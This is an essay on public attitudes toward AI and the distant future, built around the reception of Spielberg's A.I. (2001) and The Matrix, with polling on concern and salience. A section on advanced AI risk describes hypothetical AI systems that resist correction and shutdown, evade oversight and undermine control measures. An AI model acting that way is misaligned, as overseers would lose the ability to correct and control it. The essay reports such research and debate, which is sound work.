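# Public attitudes toward the future and the reception of AI in film and news

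## The question and the evidence that bears on it

Researchers who study public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) ask what people expect of the technology, how much it worries them and whether they want anyone to act on it. They mostly use opinion polls, counts of news coverage and experiments. Commentators have sometimes judged attitudes by how well films did, which is a rougher guide. One such film is *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which Steven Spielberg wrote and directed after taking over the project from Stanley Kubrick. It follows a robot boy who wants his human mother to love him, and it sold fewer tickets in North America than the industry had expected.

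On 30 July 2001, a month after *A.I.* was released, Tim Race wrote in The New York Times that its sales "may say something significant about the public's current attitude toward technology". Broderick (2001), in *Technology?*, forwarded the opening of the column to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. A few days later, the film-maker Lloyd Kaufman (2001) summarised Race's theory in *Artificial Intelligence Invades the NY Times*. By his account, Race thought that *The Matrix* did well in 1999 because the internet boom was at its height, and that *A.I.* did badly because technology shares had since collapsed. A broader version of the inference leaves out the stock market: a major film titled *A.I.* disappointed at the American box office, so the public does not care about AI, or about the distant future (decades or more ahead, beyond most people's personal plans).

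That conclusion follows only if people stayed away because of the subject. Kaufman suggested that they stayed away because the film was dull and rambling, had no guns, and starred a child, whereas *The Matrix* starred Keanu Reeves. He also described *The Matrix* as about an hour shorter, though the real difference is about ten minutes. By Race's logic, he wrote, the failure of a Kevin Costner baseball film would show that Americans were sick of baseball. The comparison is fair, because a film's takings are a single number that combines the effects of its story, stars, marketing and release date.

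The public would also have had to be weary of technology in 2001, and journalists at the time disagreed about whether it was. A month after Race's column, *The Mood Now* (Walczak, Starr and colleagues, 2001) reported in Business Week that the dot-com collapse had not shaken Americans' faith in technology.

Japanese ticket sales offer a partial check. Finney (2001), in *AI BO and Aibo*, told the Extropians that the film was setting opening records in Japan while doing poorly in the United States, and mentioned the Japanese fondness for robots. Like Race, Finney linked ticket sales to attitudes, but he compared two publics' responses to the same film, so its quality cannot explain the whole difference. Marketing still could, and an opening weekend shows only how many people wanted to see a film before most of them knew what it was like. The film also opened in first place in the United States,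 but its takings fell by about half within a week, which looks more like disappointment with the film than indifference to its subject.

The last steps of the inference are the weakest. They depend on interest in a fairy tale about a robot child reflecting interest in real AI, and on interest in real AI reflecting how much people care about the distant future. Someone may worry a great deal about the world their grandchildren will live in but have no interest in science fiction, or may watch every robot film without ever thinking about the year 2100.

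### What advanced AI risk means

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that future AI systems, acting on their own or misused by people, will cause disaster for a whole society or all of humanity. The most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

It is easy to picture someone misusing an AI system to design a weapon or break into a power grid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. When the experts were asked for their three greatest worries for 2025 to 2030, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of them picked it, so they were far from agreeing on what to fear most.

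Loss of control is harder to picture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". People might give up control passively by handing over one decision after another, or the systems might actively undermine the measures meant to control them.

The argument that AI systems could actively resist correction starts with how they are trained. Developers reward some outputs over others rather than writing a modern system's behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what aims the training has produced. If a very capable system ends up with an aim slightly different from the one its developers wanted, it could resist correction without any malice toward people, because almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has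 money and computing power. If it also plans better than its overseers, they may not get another chance to correct the aim.

Each step is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field that over 100 independent experts helped guide, covers the disagreement. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, loss of control could occur if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Some experts think this implausible, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals, while others think it likely enough to matter. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

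Many people in the field take the danger seriously. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task.

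Some individual estimates from 2026 are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. These are personal judgements under different conditions, so it would make no sense to average them. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers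 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but treats even that as a reason to keep monitoring.

### Attention, belief, concern, salience and urgency

The claim that the public "does not care" about such a risk could mean at least five different things.

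| Term | Meaning | Someone who has it without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether people notice a subject: the news they see, the films they watch | A man sees every *Terminator* film and thinks machines will never turn on people |
| Belief | What people hold to be true or likely | A woman thinks AI may well end humanity one day, and shrugs |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when a pollster asks | A voter tells a pollster that the thought of AI ending humanity frightens him, but never raises the subject himself |
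| Salience | How readily people bring an issue up themselves, or how high they rank it among other issues | A student talks about AI at every dinner and sees no need for anyone to do anything soon |
| Urgency | The belief that a problem needs action soon, which shows in the priority people give it and in what they do about it | |

The inference from *A.I.* treats buying a cinema ticket, which is a form of attention, as evidence of concern or urgency, but levels of attention, concern and urgency can differ widely. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found that about two-thirds of American adults had seen news about AI at least weekly, and 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a threat to human survival. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll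 of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both, so most of the 6% must have named AI for some other reason.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Most did not name existential threat. An open question measures which worries are most salient, so a researcher who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance might still answer with disinformation.

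Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue has low salience, meaning few people rank it highly, elites and institutions settle it with little pressure from voters. But salience is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask for "the most important problem facing this country today". Wlezien (2003) argues in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that the answers combine how much an issue matters to a person (I) with how far things are from what that person wants (P), and that people name the issue with the highest product, I × P.

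Suppose a voter picks the most important problem by multiplying each issue's importance by the size of the problem. She scores AI at 3 for importance and 4 for size, which makes 12, and inflation at 4 and 2, which makes 8, so she names AI. If prices then jump and the size of the inflation problem rises from 2 to 5, inflation scores 20 and she names it instead, although her view of AI has not changed. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, got very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

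The usual wording is also poorly suited to measuring concern about the distant future because it covers only one country and the present. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 900 American adults to four versions of the question in 2009. With the usual wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today, 14% when it was about the world in the future, and 25% when it was about the most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it". Mentions of the economy fell from 49% to 10% across the four versions. A telephone survey using the first and last wordings gave a similar result. So a low place for AI on a list of today's national problems is weak evidence that people do not care about where AI is heading. But the experiment does not show that people would act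 on such concerns, since they can name a future danger when prompted and then return to more immediate worries.

### Three accounts of what films do

One account is that films about AI make people more afraid of it. People have met thinking machines mostly on screen, where the machines often kill, and they carry that fear over to real ones. "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking," the AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. This account is convenient for people who think the fear is excessive. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young write on the website Good Authority that defenders of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, accuse campaigners of scaremongering with talk of "killer robots". But fear that comes from a film can still be justified. Trippenbach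 and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public over a real danger.

The same authors think films about AI have had the opposite effect, lowering urgency by making the danger look like fantasy. They argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains rather than policy. They work on campaigns themselves, and other campaigners share the complaint. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large dangers, recalls that every early article about the group's AI work "had a Terminator in it". Fear and disbelief can be hard to tell apart. In the BBC's *AI threats*, a British television presenter interviewing a researcher who had warned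 of an existential threat in 2023 said "I think of the Terminator", which could express alarm or dismiss the warning as fiction. The organisers of the warning had used Pixar's *WALL-E* as an illustration, so they evidently thought a film could help.

Films may instead matter little, and events, news and personal experience may drive opinion. Carpenter and Young surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that neither the phrase "killer robots" nor a reminder of science-fiction films changed the views of the public as a whole on autonomous weapons. Only heavy viewers of science fiction responded to the reminder. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the poll for The Argument, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI a salient issue. Since late 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked small online samples of Americans to list possible causes of human extinction, and the share naming AI rose from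 7% to 34% by 2026. The survey's author suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about misbehaving AI systems caused the rise, but this is a guess based on timing. Politics may matter as well. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 among American liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, and it seems unlikely that the two groups watched different enough films to explain this.

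The accounts can overlap, because a film could both raise concern and lower urgency. A viewer might tell a pollster they are worried but not take the worry seriously enough to act on it. The accounts differ, however, in what they imply about the poor sales of *A.I.* If films spread fear, the poor sales left Americans slightly less afraid than a hit would have. If films make danger seem like fantasy, the poor sales slightly helped the cause of AI safety. If films hardly matter, the sales made little difference to public attitudes.

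### The kinds of evidence

Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because researchers randomly assign some people to see a clip or a phrase and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. Their main weakness is that answers given minutes after one brief exposure are a poor guide to the effects of decades of films and headlines.

Surveys can reach a fair cross-section of the public, but the answers depend heavily on the wording, as the jump from 1% to 25% in the experiment by Yeager and colleagues shows.

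Counts of news coverage show how much journalists published about AI and when, but not what readers took in or whether the coverage influenced readers or the other way round. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison, also writing for Good Authority, call the direction of influence a chicken-and-egg question, because coverage can make an issue more prominent in people's minds, but editors also follow what their audience already wants to read.

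Testimony from AI researchers and campaigners can show how a film affected a particular person's thinking, which no count can do. But these people are unusual, often have a cause to promote, and are recalling films they saw years earlier.

Ticket sales and reviews record what people paid to see and what critics thought at the time. Their weakness, which Kaufman focused on in 2001, is that they measure the response to a whole film, not just to its subject.

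## How audiences and critics received A.I., from 2001 to 2026

*A.I.* began as a 2,000-word story, "Supertoys Last All Summer Long", which the British author Brian Aldiss wrote for *Harper's Bazaar* in 1969. According to an essay from Bangor University, Kubrick started work on an adaptation in 1976, thinking of it as a modern *Pinocchio*, and went through several writers over two decades. He had no good way to put the robot boy on screen, because computer effects were too crude and he filmed so slowly that a child actor would have visibly aged during the shoot. He suggested that Spielberg direct it, but Spielberg resisted. After Kubrick died in 1999, his family and colleagues asked again, and Spielberg agreed. He wrote the script himself from a 90-page outline that the novelist Ian Watson had produced for Kubrick.

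The story takes place in the 22nd century, after rising seas have drowned the coastal cities. David, the first robot child able to love, goes to live with Monica and Henry Swinton, whose own son is in suspended animation with a rare disease. Monica activates the programming that makes David love her. Then the son recovers and comes home, a few accidents make David look dangerous, and Monica abandons him in a forest rather than return him to his makers, who would destroy him. David remembers *Pinocchio* and sets out to find the Blue Fairy, who he thinks can turn him into a real boy. He finds a statue of her under the sea off Coney Island and begs it until his power runs out. Two thousand years later, humans have died out, ice covers Manhattan, and evolved robots find David and revive him. They recreate Monica for a single day, which he spends with her.

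Nothing in the film suggests that robots are to blame for the end of humanity. Most of the cruelty comes from people, who cheer as showmen destroy old robots in an arena. The robots of the far future admire their makers, and Christianity Today's review round-up, *Hot from the Oven*, mentions their high praise for human "genius". People who skipped the film in 2001 were turning down a sad fairy tale about a child and his mother, hardly a warning about advanced AI.

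### Ticket sales

*Artificial Intelligence*, the page for *A.I.* on the box-office database The Numbers, lists ticket sales of $29.35 million on the film's opening weekend in the United States and Canada, $78.6 million there in total and $157.3 million elsewhere, for a worldwide total of $235.9 million. Estimates of the budget run from $90 million to $100 million. These figures do not show how much profit the film made, if any, because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales and the studios also paid for advertising.

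The box-office multiple, a film's total takings in a country divided by its opening-weekend takings there, is a rough sign of word of mouth. For *A.I.* in North America it is 78.6 ÷ 29.35, or about 2.7. The table compares this with *Pearl Harbor*, another big release that summer, and with three films that Dan Fellman, Warner Bros.' head of distribution, brought up when he discussed *A.I.*'s opening. The figures for *Pearl Harbor* come from The Numbers' *Pearl Harbor (2001)*.

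| Film | Opening weekend | North American total | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eyes Wide Shut* (Kubrick, 1999) | $21.7 million | about $56 million | 2.6 |
| *A.I.* (2001) | $29.4 million | $78.6 million | 2.7 |
| *Pearl Harbor* (2001) | $59.1 million | $198.5 million | 3.4 |
| *The Truman Show* (1998) | $31.5 million | about $125 million | 4.0 |
| *Saving Private Ryan* (Spielberg, 1998) | $30.5 million | over $200 million | over 6.5 |

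*A.I.* earned almost as much in its opening weekend as *Saving Private Ryan*, but its earnings then fell about as fast as those of Kubrick's last film, *Eyes Wide Shut*. Fellman was hoping for a total of more than $100 million, which would have required *A.I.* to earn 3.4 times its opening-weekend gross, as *Pearl Harbor* did.

Even 2.7 may be slightly too high, because the Fourth of July fell on the first Wednesday of the run. The film took $16.2 million between that Monday and Thursday. On the same four days the next week, it took $5.3 million, or 38% of what it had made over the weekend before. At that rate, it would have made about $11 million from Monday to Thursday of the first week, and the multiple would have been about 2.5. This correction is rough, since some of the people who saw the film on the holiday would otherwise have gone the following weekend.

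Takings for *A.I.* fell by 52% on its second weekend, which was close to normal that summer. *The Fast and the Furious* had just lost 50% on its second weekend, and the Los Angeles Business Journal reported rapid drops for almost all the season's big openers. The Irish Times' *The money returns* describes the tactic behind such falls as "front-loading", in which studios try to make as much as possible in the first week and accept a steep decline afterwards. The third weekend of *A.I.* is better evidence that something was wrong. Takings fell by another 63%, and although some cinemas had dropped the film, average takings per cinema also fell by 57%. *A.I.* made three-quarters of its North American money in its first ten days.

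*A.I.* fared differently in Japan. The trade paper Screen Daily reported that it sold 1,037,879 tickets there on its first Saturday and Sunday, a national record and 13% more than *Star Wars: Episode I* had sold in 1999. A promotion helped by cutting the ticket price from ¥1,800 to ¥1,000 across most of the country, but the film also kept drawing audiences after its opening. It had taken $65.3 million by its seventh weekend, according to Screen Daily, and went on to take over $78 million in all. At the end of November, Screen Daily reported, Japanese cinema owners gave it their award for the highest-grossing foreign film.

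Dividing $78 million by the $11.6 million opening gives a Japanese multiple of 6.7. This is not directly comparable with the American multiple of 2.7, because films tend to run longer in Japan and cheap tickets held down the opening figure. If every ticket that weekend had cost full price, the multiple would still have been above 4. Finney had only the opening figure, but the film's long run suggests that Japanese audiences liked it.

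Two-thirds of the film's takings came from outside North America, but half of that came from Japan. All other countries together contributed about $79 million, roughly as much as North America. The high overseas share therefore reflects the film's popularity in Japan more than a warmer reception across the rest of the world, though the film did open at number one in Britain that September, with £2.3 million, according to *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the box-office site 25th Frame.

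Even Japan's enthusiasm for the film depends on the measure. The film earned as much in Japan as in North America, which has well over twice the population, so the average Japanese person spent about two and a half times as much on it. But a full-price Japanese ticket cost about $15, while the average American ticket cost less than $6, so the number of tickets sold per person was much closer. However, Japanese people went to the cinema far less often than Americans, so the film made up a much larger share of the tickets they bought.

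### Grades and reviews

*A.I.* got a C+ from CinemaScore, which surveys North American audiences on a film's opening night and grades films from A+ to F. That is a poor result, since first-night audiences have usually been looking forward to the film. ComingSoon's *Disclosure Day CinemaScore Hints Audience Is Divided on Steven Spielberg’s Sci-Fi Film* reports that the B for *Disclosure Day*, Spielberg's 2026 film about UFOs, tied for the second-lowest grade of his career, which makes the grade for *A.I.* the lowest. Films with higher grades tend to have higher multiples (total domestic gross divided by opening-weekend gross), so the film's multiple of 2.7 is consistent with its C+.

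Fellman told reporters that over 80% of the opening audience had rated *A.I.* good to excellent. His figure and CinemaScore's result could both be right, because "good" can be a lukewarm answer and a studio benefits from grouping it with "excellent". The Los Angeles Times' *Moviegoers Mixed on 'A.I.'* (2001) describes an Entertainment Weekly online poll of 777 moviegoers, who gave the film a B-minus. Of those polled, 44% said it was worse than they had expected. Professional critics averaged a B-plus. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll may overstate strong feelings, but its results, like CinemaScore's, indicate that audiences were lukewarm.

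Critics mostly liked *A.I.* On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 76% of 201 reviews are favourable, though some date from long after 2001, and the summary on the site's page, *A.I.: Artificial Intelligence*, calls the film "fascinating". Metacritic, which converts reviews into scores, gives it 65 out of 100 from 32 critics. Individual opinions varied widely. Rosenbaum (2001), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, called it a masterpiece. Roger Ebert gave it three stars out of four and found it "wonderful and maddening". John Podhoretz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought it "really, really, really bad".

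The cool response to *A.I.* came mainly from American audiences, rather than from critics or Japanese audiences. Critics and audiences also disagree about films on subjects other than AI. *Disclosure Day*, for example, had mostly good reviews, 81% of them favourable according to ComingSoon, but a lukewarm grade from its audience.

### The argument from weariness

Tim Race's New York Times column of 30 July 2001, which linked the film's poor sales to public attitudes toward technology, had the headline "'A.I.' Caught in Tech Weariness". In the part that Broderick forwarded, Race noted that the film had dropped out of the top ten only four weeks after its debut. That is accurate, as it was twelfth on its fourth weekend. He added that Spielberg and Warner Bros. had probably expected more after *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* and *E.T.*

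The same newspaper had published a more hopeful article on the AI business a month before it treated *A.I.* as a symptom of fatigue with technology. The Kurzweil Library's *Artificial Intelligence for the New Millennium* (2001) reproduces part of this Times article, which suggested that the film might "awaken venture capitalists" to research on the emotional side of machine intelligence. Researchers hoped it would build support for software that responds to people's feelings.

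On its opening weekend, the film took more per cinema than any other in wide release. This counts against weariness, which should have kept many people away from the start because they knew the subject from the title. It does not rule weariness out, since someone defending Race could reply that Spielberg's admirers came first and the weary majority never came. A review that The Numbers published in 2011 also treated the opening as disappointing, because *The Fast and the Furious* had opened with more than $40 million a week earlier.

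If public attitudes toward technology hurt *A.I.*, other films about technology should also have suffered. The Numbers' *Week Domestic Box Office July 20, 2001* (2001) lists *Jurassic Park III*, in which people flee dinosaurs that a company has cloned, at $102.3 million after nine days, well above what *A.I.* made in its whole North American run. But TIME (2001) listed *Final Fantasy*, a computer-animated science-fiction film, among the summer's letdowns, with $19 million by 18 July. Neither example settles much. *Jurassic Park III* was a sequel, and people went for the dinosaurs, while *Final Fantasy* had no human actors on screen. There are also so few films to compare that one can find an example to support either view.

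The stock market crash, which Kaufman says Race also blamed, is not a much better explanation, and the evidence for it is mostly a coincidence of dates. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that summer ticket revenue was up 10% on the year before, so the crash had not made Americans too poor or too gloomy to go out. Technology shares had also crashed in Japan, where the film was a hit, and Business Week found Americans' faith in technology intact that summer.

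### Other explanations

Many people seem to have expected a different film. TIME summed up the advance publicity as "Spielberg's next E.T.", and the trade report that Finney passed on in July 2001 blamed the fall in sales on a "darker than expected" story. Fellman said that the film might differ a little from what people were expecting. In the Entertainment Weekly poll, 44% found it worse than expected, which also suggests a mismatch, although the result does not show what they had expected.

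The studios had tried to keep audiences from taking *A.I.* for a family film. They made no action figures and promoted it with an online game that ran across more than forty websites. This partly worked. In an earlier message, *AI BO*, Finney (2001) quoted studio data showing that 80% of the opening audience was 25 or older, so few parents can have brought small children by mistake. But adults can want a comforting film too, and they had lighter ones to choose from that July. Five days after *A.I.*, Warner Bros. released a family comedy, *Cats & Dogs*, which had made $77.0 million after 23 days, according to The Numbers. That was nearly as much as *A.I.* made in its entire North American run.

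Competition from familiar titles may also have hurt *A.I.* Salmon (2002), in *Felix at the movies*, noted that the four biggest opening weekends of 2001 were all for films with familiar names, such as *Harry Potter* and *Planet of the Apes*. *A.I.* had two famous directors but no franchise, which could explain why it did not open higher, but not why sales fell so fast afterwards.

A common complaint was that Kubrick's and Spielberg's styles did not mix. Jeff Strickler of the Minneapolis Star-Tribune, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, called the film "a collection of extremes that tend to cancel each other out". One viewer in a Kubrick discussion group thought it failed as both a Kubrick film and a Spielberg film. Another found it too maudlin for adults and too sexual for children.

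Critics often concluded that Spielberg had sweetened a dark Kubrick story, but Spielberg and Watson both denied it. Spielberg said in 2002 that the teddy bear, the scenes in the family home and the last twenty minutes came from Kubrick, and that the dark middle part was his own. Watson said that the final scenes were exactly what he had written for Kubrick. The critics seem to have been wrong about who did what, but they could still be right that the ending was mawkish.

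Mick LaSalle of the San Francisco Chronicle found the film mawkish. He wrote in 2001 that the cruellest parodist of Spielberg could not have devised anything "more precious, more shallow or more patently ridiculous", a line that Salon's *Steven Spielberg’s “A.I. Artificial Intelligence” foretold our solitude* quotes. Watson complained that quite a few American critics had also misunderstood the ending, because they took the slender beings in the last scenes for aliens. Spry (2026), in *It's been 25 years since 'A.I. Artificial Intelligence'*, still refers to "humanoid aliens", although a caption in the same article correctly calls them advanced mechas, the film's word for robots.

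This confusion matters when using the film as evidence about attitudes to the distant future. Only the last scenes take place thousands of years ahead, and their main idea about AI is that intelligent machines have outlived humanity. Viewers who mistook the machines for aliens missed that idea, so their boredom or annoyance cannot have been a response to it.

Watson's own theory was that *A.I.* was "too poetical and intellectual in general for American tastes". This is at least an attempt to explain the film's different reception in Japan, where audiences saw the same ending and mixture of styles. But Watson also wrongly believed the film was the year's fourth-highest earner worldwide (it was sixteenth), and calling the public too unintellectual is an easy way to explain a disappointment.

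Most of these explanations fit the sales pattern better than weariness does, because disappointment with a film reduces sales only after the first audiences have seen it. The sales figures cannot show which of these explanations mattered, though, because a bad ending, a confusing mixture of styles and a story darker than the advertising would all reduce sales through word of mouth.

Better data could have separated these explanations. The most useful survey would have asked people who knew about the film but never bought a ticket why they stayed away, since opening-night polls miss them. Testing the weariness explanation would require asking a group of people what they thought of technology before the film came out, then finding out whether they went. Sales by city would be a cheaper substitute. If Race was right, *A.I.* should have done unusually badly for a Spielberg film in places such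 as San Jose, where many people lost their jobs in the crash.

The studios could have tested the ending by showing some preview audiences a version that stopped with David under the sea and comparing the grades. They could also have run a warm trailer in some cities and a grim one in others. If the advertising was the problem, the warm trailer should have produced a bigger opening and a steeper fall in ticket sales afterward.

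### How the film's reputation changed

Critics began to think better of *A.I.* years before ChatGPT, so the AI boom cannot have started the reappraisal. Jonathan Rosenbaum, an admirer from the start, called it "a very great and deeply misunderstood film" in 2009. Ebert raised his rating to four stars in 2011 and added the film to his list of great movies. In January 2013 the British critic Mark Kermode apologised to Spielberg for misjudging it in 2001, and he came to regard it as Spielberg's "enduring masterpiece". When the BBC polled 177 critics in 2016 on the best films since 2000, *A.I.* came 83rd.

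Two lists from July 2025 suggest that the old gap between critics and audiences has not closed. Rolling Stone ranked A.I. 61st among the best films of the century, while readers of The New York Times ranked it 258th. The comparison is loose, since the lists had different voters and probably different rules, but a few critics reconsidering the film does not show that the wider audience did.

Not every critic came to admire the film. The Irish Times (2024) found only "ho-hum competence" in the direction and called the set pieces unmemorable. But Rosenbaum (2024) was still fascinated by the film that same summer, and in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* he regarded it as a living work by a dead film-maker.

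For its 25th anniversary, *A.I.* returned to British cinemas in May 2026 and screened at the Chicago Critics Film Festival. A reviewer at the festival found the film "deeply upsetting" and wrote in Cinema Sugar's *‘A.I. Artificial Intelligence’ paints a bleak picture of humanity and parenthood* that it had largely faded from public memory before people rediscovered it. A new high-definition disc will go on sale in Britain on 14 December 2026, according to Heath (2026) in *Steven Spielberg’s 2001 sci-fi 'A.I. Artificial Intelligence' to get 4K SteelBook release*.

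### Whether it foresaw today's AI

The anniversary also prompted several essays on how much the film had predicted. Spry finds it "oddly prescient". Salon's essay says that critics in 2001 found it absurd that anyone would treat a robot as human, but that people now treat chatbots as primitive versions of David, confiding in them and even falling in love with them. Fast Company's *25 years ago, this scene from Steven Spielberg’s ‘A.I.’ predicted the collapse* describes Dr. Know, a talking machine that answers David's questions for a fee, as a forecast of digital oracles that tell people what they want to hear.

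Other critics who rewatched the film are unconvinced. Sexton (2026), in *When Steven Spielberg predicted AI*, concluded that Spielberg had foreseen "almost nothing related to what is happening now", because the film is more about childhood than about AI. Another critic, in Gizmodo's *Does Steven Spielberg’s ‘AI*, found it "as plausible as ever, but also more misguided".

The essay from Bangor University explains why both sides have a case. The film did not predict ChatGPT or anything like it, and David is conscious and can suffer, unlike today's systems as the essay describes them. But Kubrick and Spielberg did anticipate that people would look for companionship in machines. That is fair, but the prediction is loose enough to be hard to get wrong, especially in a retelling of *Pinocchio*. It also fits the plot imperfectly, since Salon's essay is about people who love machines that do not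 love them back, whereas Monica cannot return David's love.

The complaint in The Irish Times comes closest to advanced AI risk. The critic saw no sense of the internet in the film, let alone of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines that can design better machines quickly leave human intelligence far behind. By the last scenes of *A.I.*, machines have surpassed humans, but the audience never sees how because it happens during the two thousand years that David spends switched off under the ice.

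## The Matrix and other films about AI

*The Matrix*, which Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed, opened in the United States on 31 March 1999, two years before *A.I.* Keanu Reeves plays a programmer who hacks into computers under the name Neo. A rebel leader named Morpheus offers him a choice between a blue pill, which will return him to his ordinary life, and a red pill, which will show him the truth. Neo takes the red pill and wakes up in a pod with cables running into his body.

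The real year is about 2199. Humanity lost a war against intelligent machines in the 21st century. People had blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines began to farm humans for their bodies' energy. The Matrix is a computer simulation of the late 1990s that keeps the captives quiet.

*The Matrix* presents a far darker picture of machines than *A.I.* does. If the rebels never won, its world would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive only as livestock. If the public had no interest in stories about where AI might lead, we would expect few people to have seen the film.

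### Ticket sales

The Numbers' page *The Matrix (1999)* lists a gross in the United States and Canada of $27.8 million for the opening weekend and about $171.4 million for the full first run, a box-office multiple of 6.2. (The site gives 6.49 because it includes later re-releases.) The film opened on a Wednesday and made $9.6 million before its first weekend. Without that money the multiple is 5.8, more than twice the 2.7 for *A.I.* In CinemaScore's survey of opening-night audiences, *The Matrix* got an A− and *A.I.* got a C+.

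*The Matrix* and *A.I.* each sold a little over five million tickets on their first weekend. *A.I.* took slightly more money because tickets cost about a tenth more in 2001 than in 1999. Takings for *The Matrix* then fell by 19% on the second weekend and 20% on the third, while those for *A.I.* fell by 52% and then 63%.

The similar openings fit poorly with Race's theory that *The Matrix* benefited from the internet boom and *A.I.* suffered from the crash, and other films from 1999 fit it even less well. *eXistenZ* and *The Thirteenth Floor*, which also have characters who cannot tell a simulated world from the real one, came out within two months of *The Matrix* but earned only about $3 million and $12 million in North America. *Bicentennial Man*, a sentimental film about a robot who wants to become human, followed in December, when technology shares were close to their peak. It starred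 Robin Williams and cost around $100 million but earned about $58 million, less than *A.I.* made after the crash.

The sequels' box office results support the same conclusion. Boxoffice Pro's *The Matrix By the Numbers* reports that *The Matrix Reloaded* opened with $91.8 million in May 2003 and eventually made $281.6 million in North America. At the time, the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, stood at less than a third of its 2000 peak. Six months later technology shares had partly recovered, but *The Matrix Revolutions* made only $139.3 million in North America. The fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections*, made $160 million worldwide in 2021 on a budget of $190 million, though it came out during the pandemic and Americans could stream it at home the same day. All four films depict humanity's struggle with the machines, so interest in that subject cannot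 explain why their results differed so much.

Lloyd Kaufman's explanation, that *The Matrix* had guns and Keanu Reeves, is better but also incomplete. Reeves had already starred in *Johnny Mnemonic* (1995), another science-fiction film about a man with a computer link in his head. It also had plenty of guns, but it grossed only about $19 million.

Some evidence connects *The Matrix* with the internet boom. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Matrix’ Shows Its Muscle* (1999) noted that reviews were particularly strong among internet users and called this appropriate given the film's themes. But Dan Fellman of Warner Bros. told the paper that the audience was heavily male on Wednesday and had broadened to most groups by the weekend. The film accounted for one in three tickets sold for that weekend's top twelve films, too many for computer enthusiasts alone to have bought.

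### What viewers and critics took from it

Critics rated *The Matrix* only slightly higher than *A.I.* *The Matrix* has 83% favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and a Metacritic score of 73, compared with 76% and 65 for *A.I.* Jonathan Rosenbaum, who thought *A.I.* was a masterpiece, called *The Matrix* "simpleminded fun for roughly the first hour" and found it tiresome by the end.

Reviewers of *The Matrix* wrote a great deal about the action and the effects. The most famous effect is "bullet time". The crew placed a row of still cameras around an actor and fired them a fraction of a second apart, so the view seems to circle him while he moves in slow motion. Philip Strick wrote in *Sight & Sound* that the Wachowskis "claim no originality of message" but that their methods were startlingly innovative. Ian Nathan of *Empire* admitted that the plot didn't stand up to scrutiny, but he didn't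 mind. Roger Ebert liked the premise but complained that the last third abandoned it for action. The film won four Academy Awards, for visual effects, editing, sound and sound effects. Directors who imitated it over the next few years mostly copied the slow motion, the martial arts and the black clothes.

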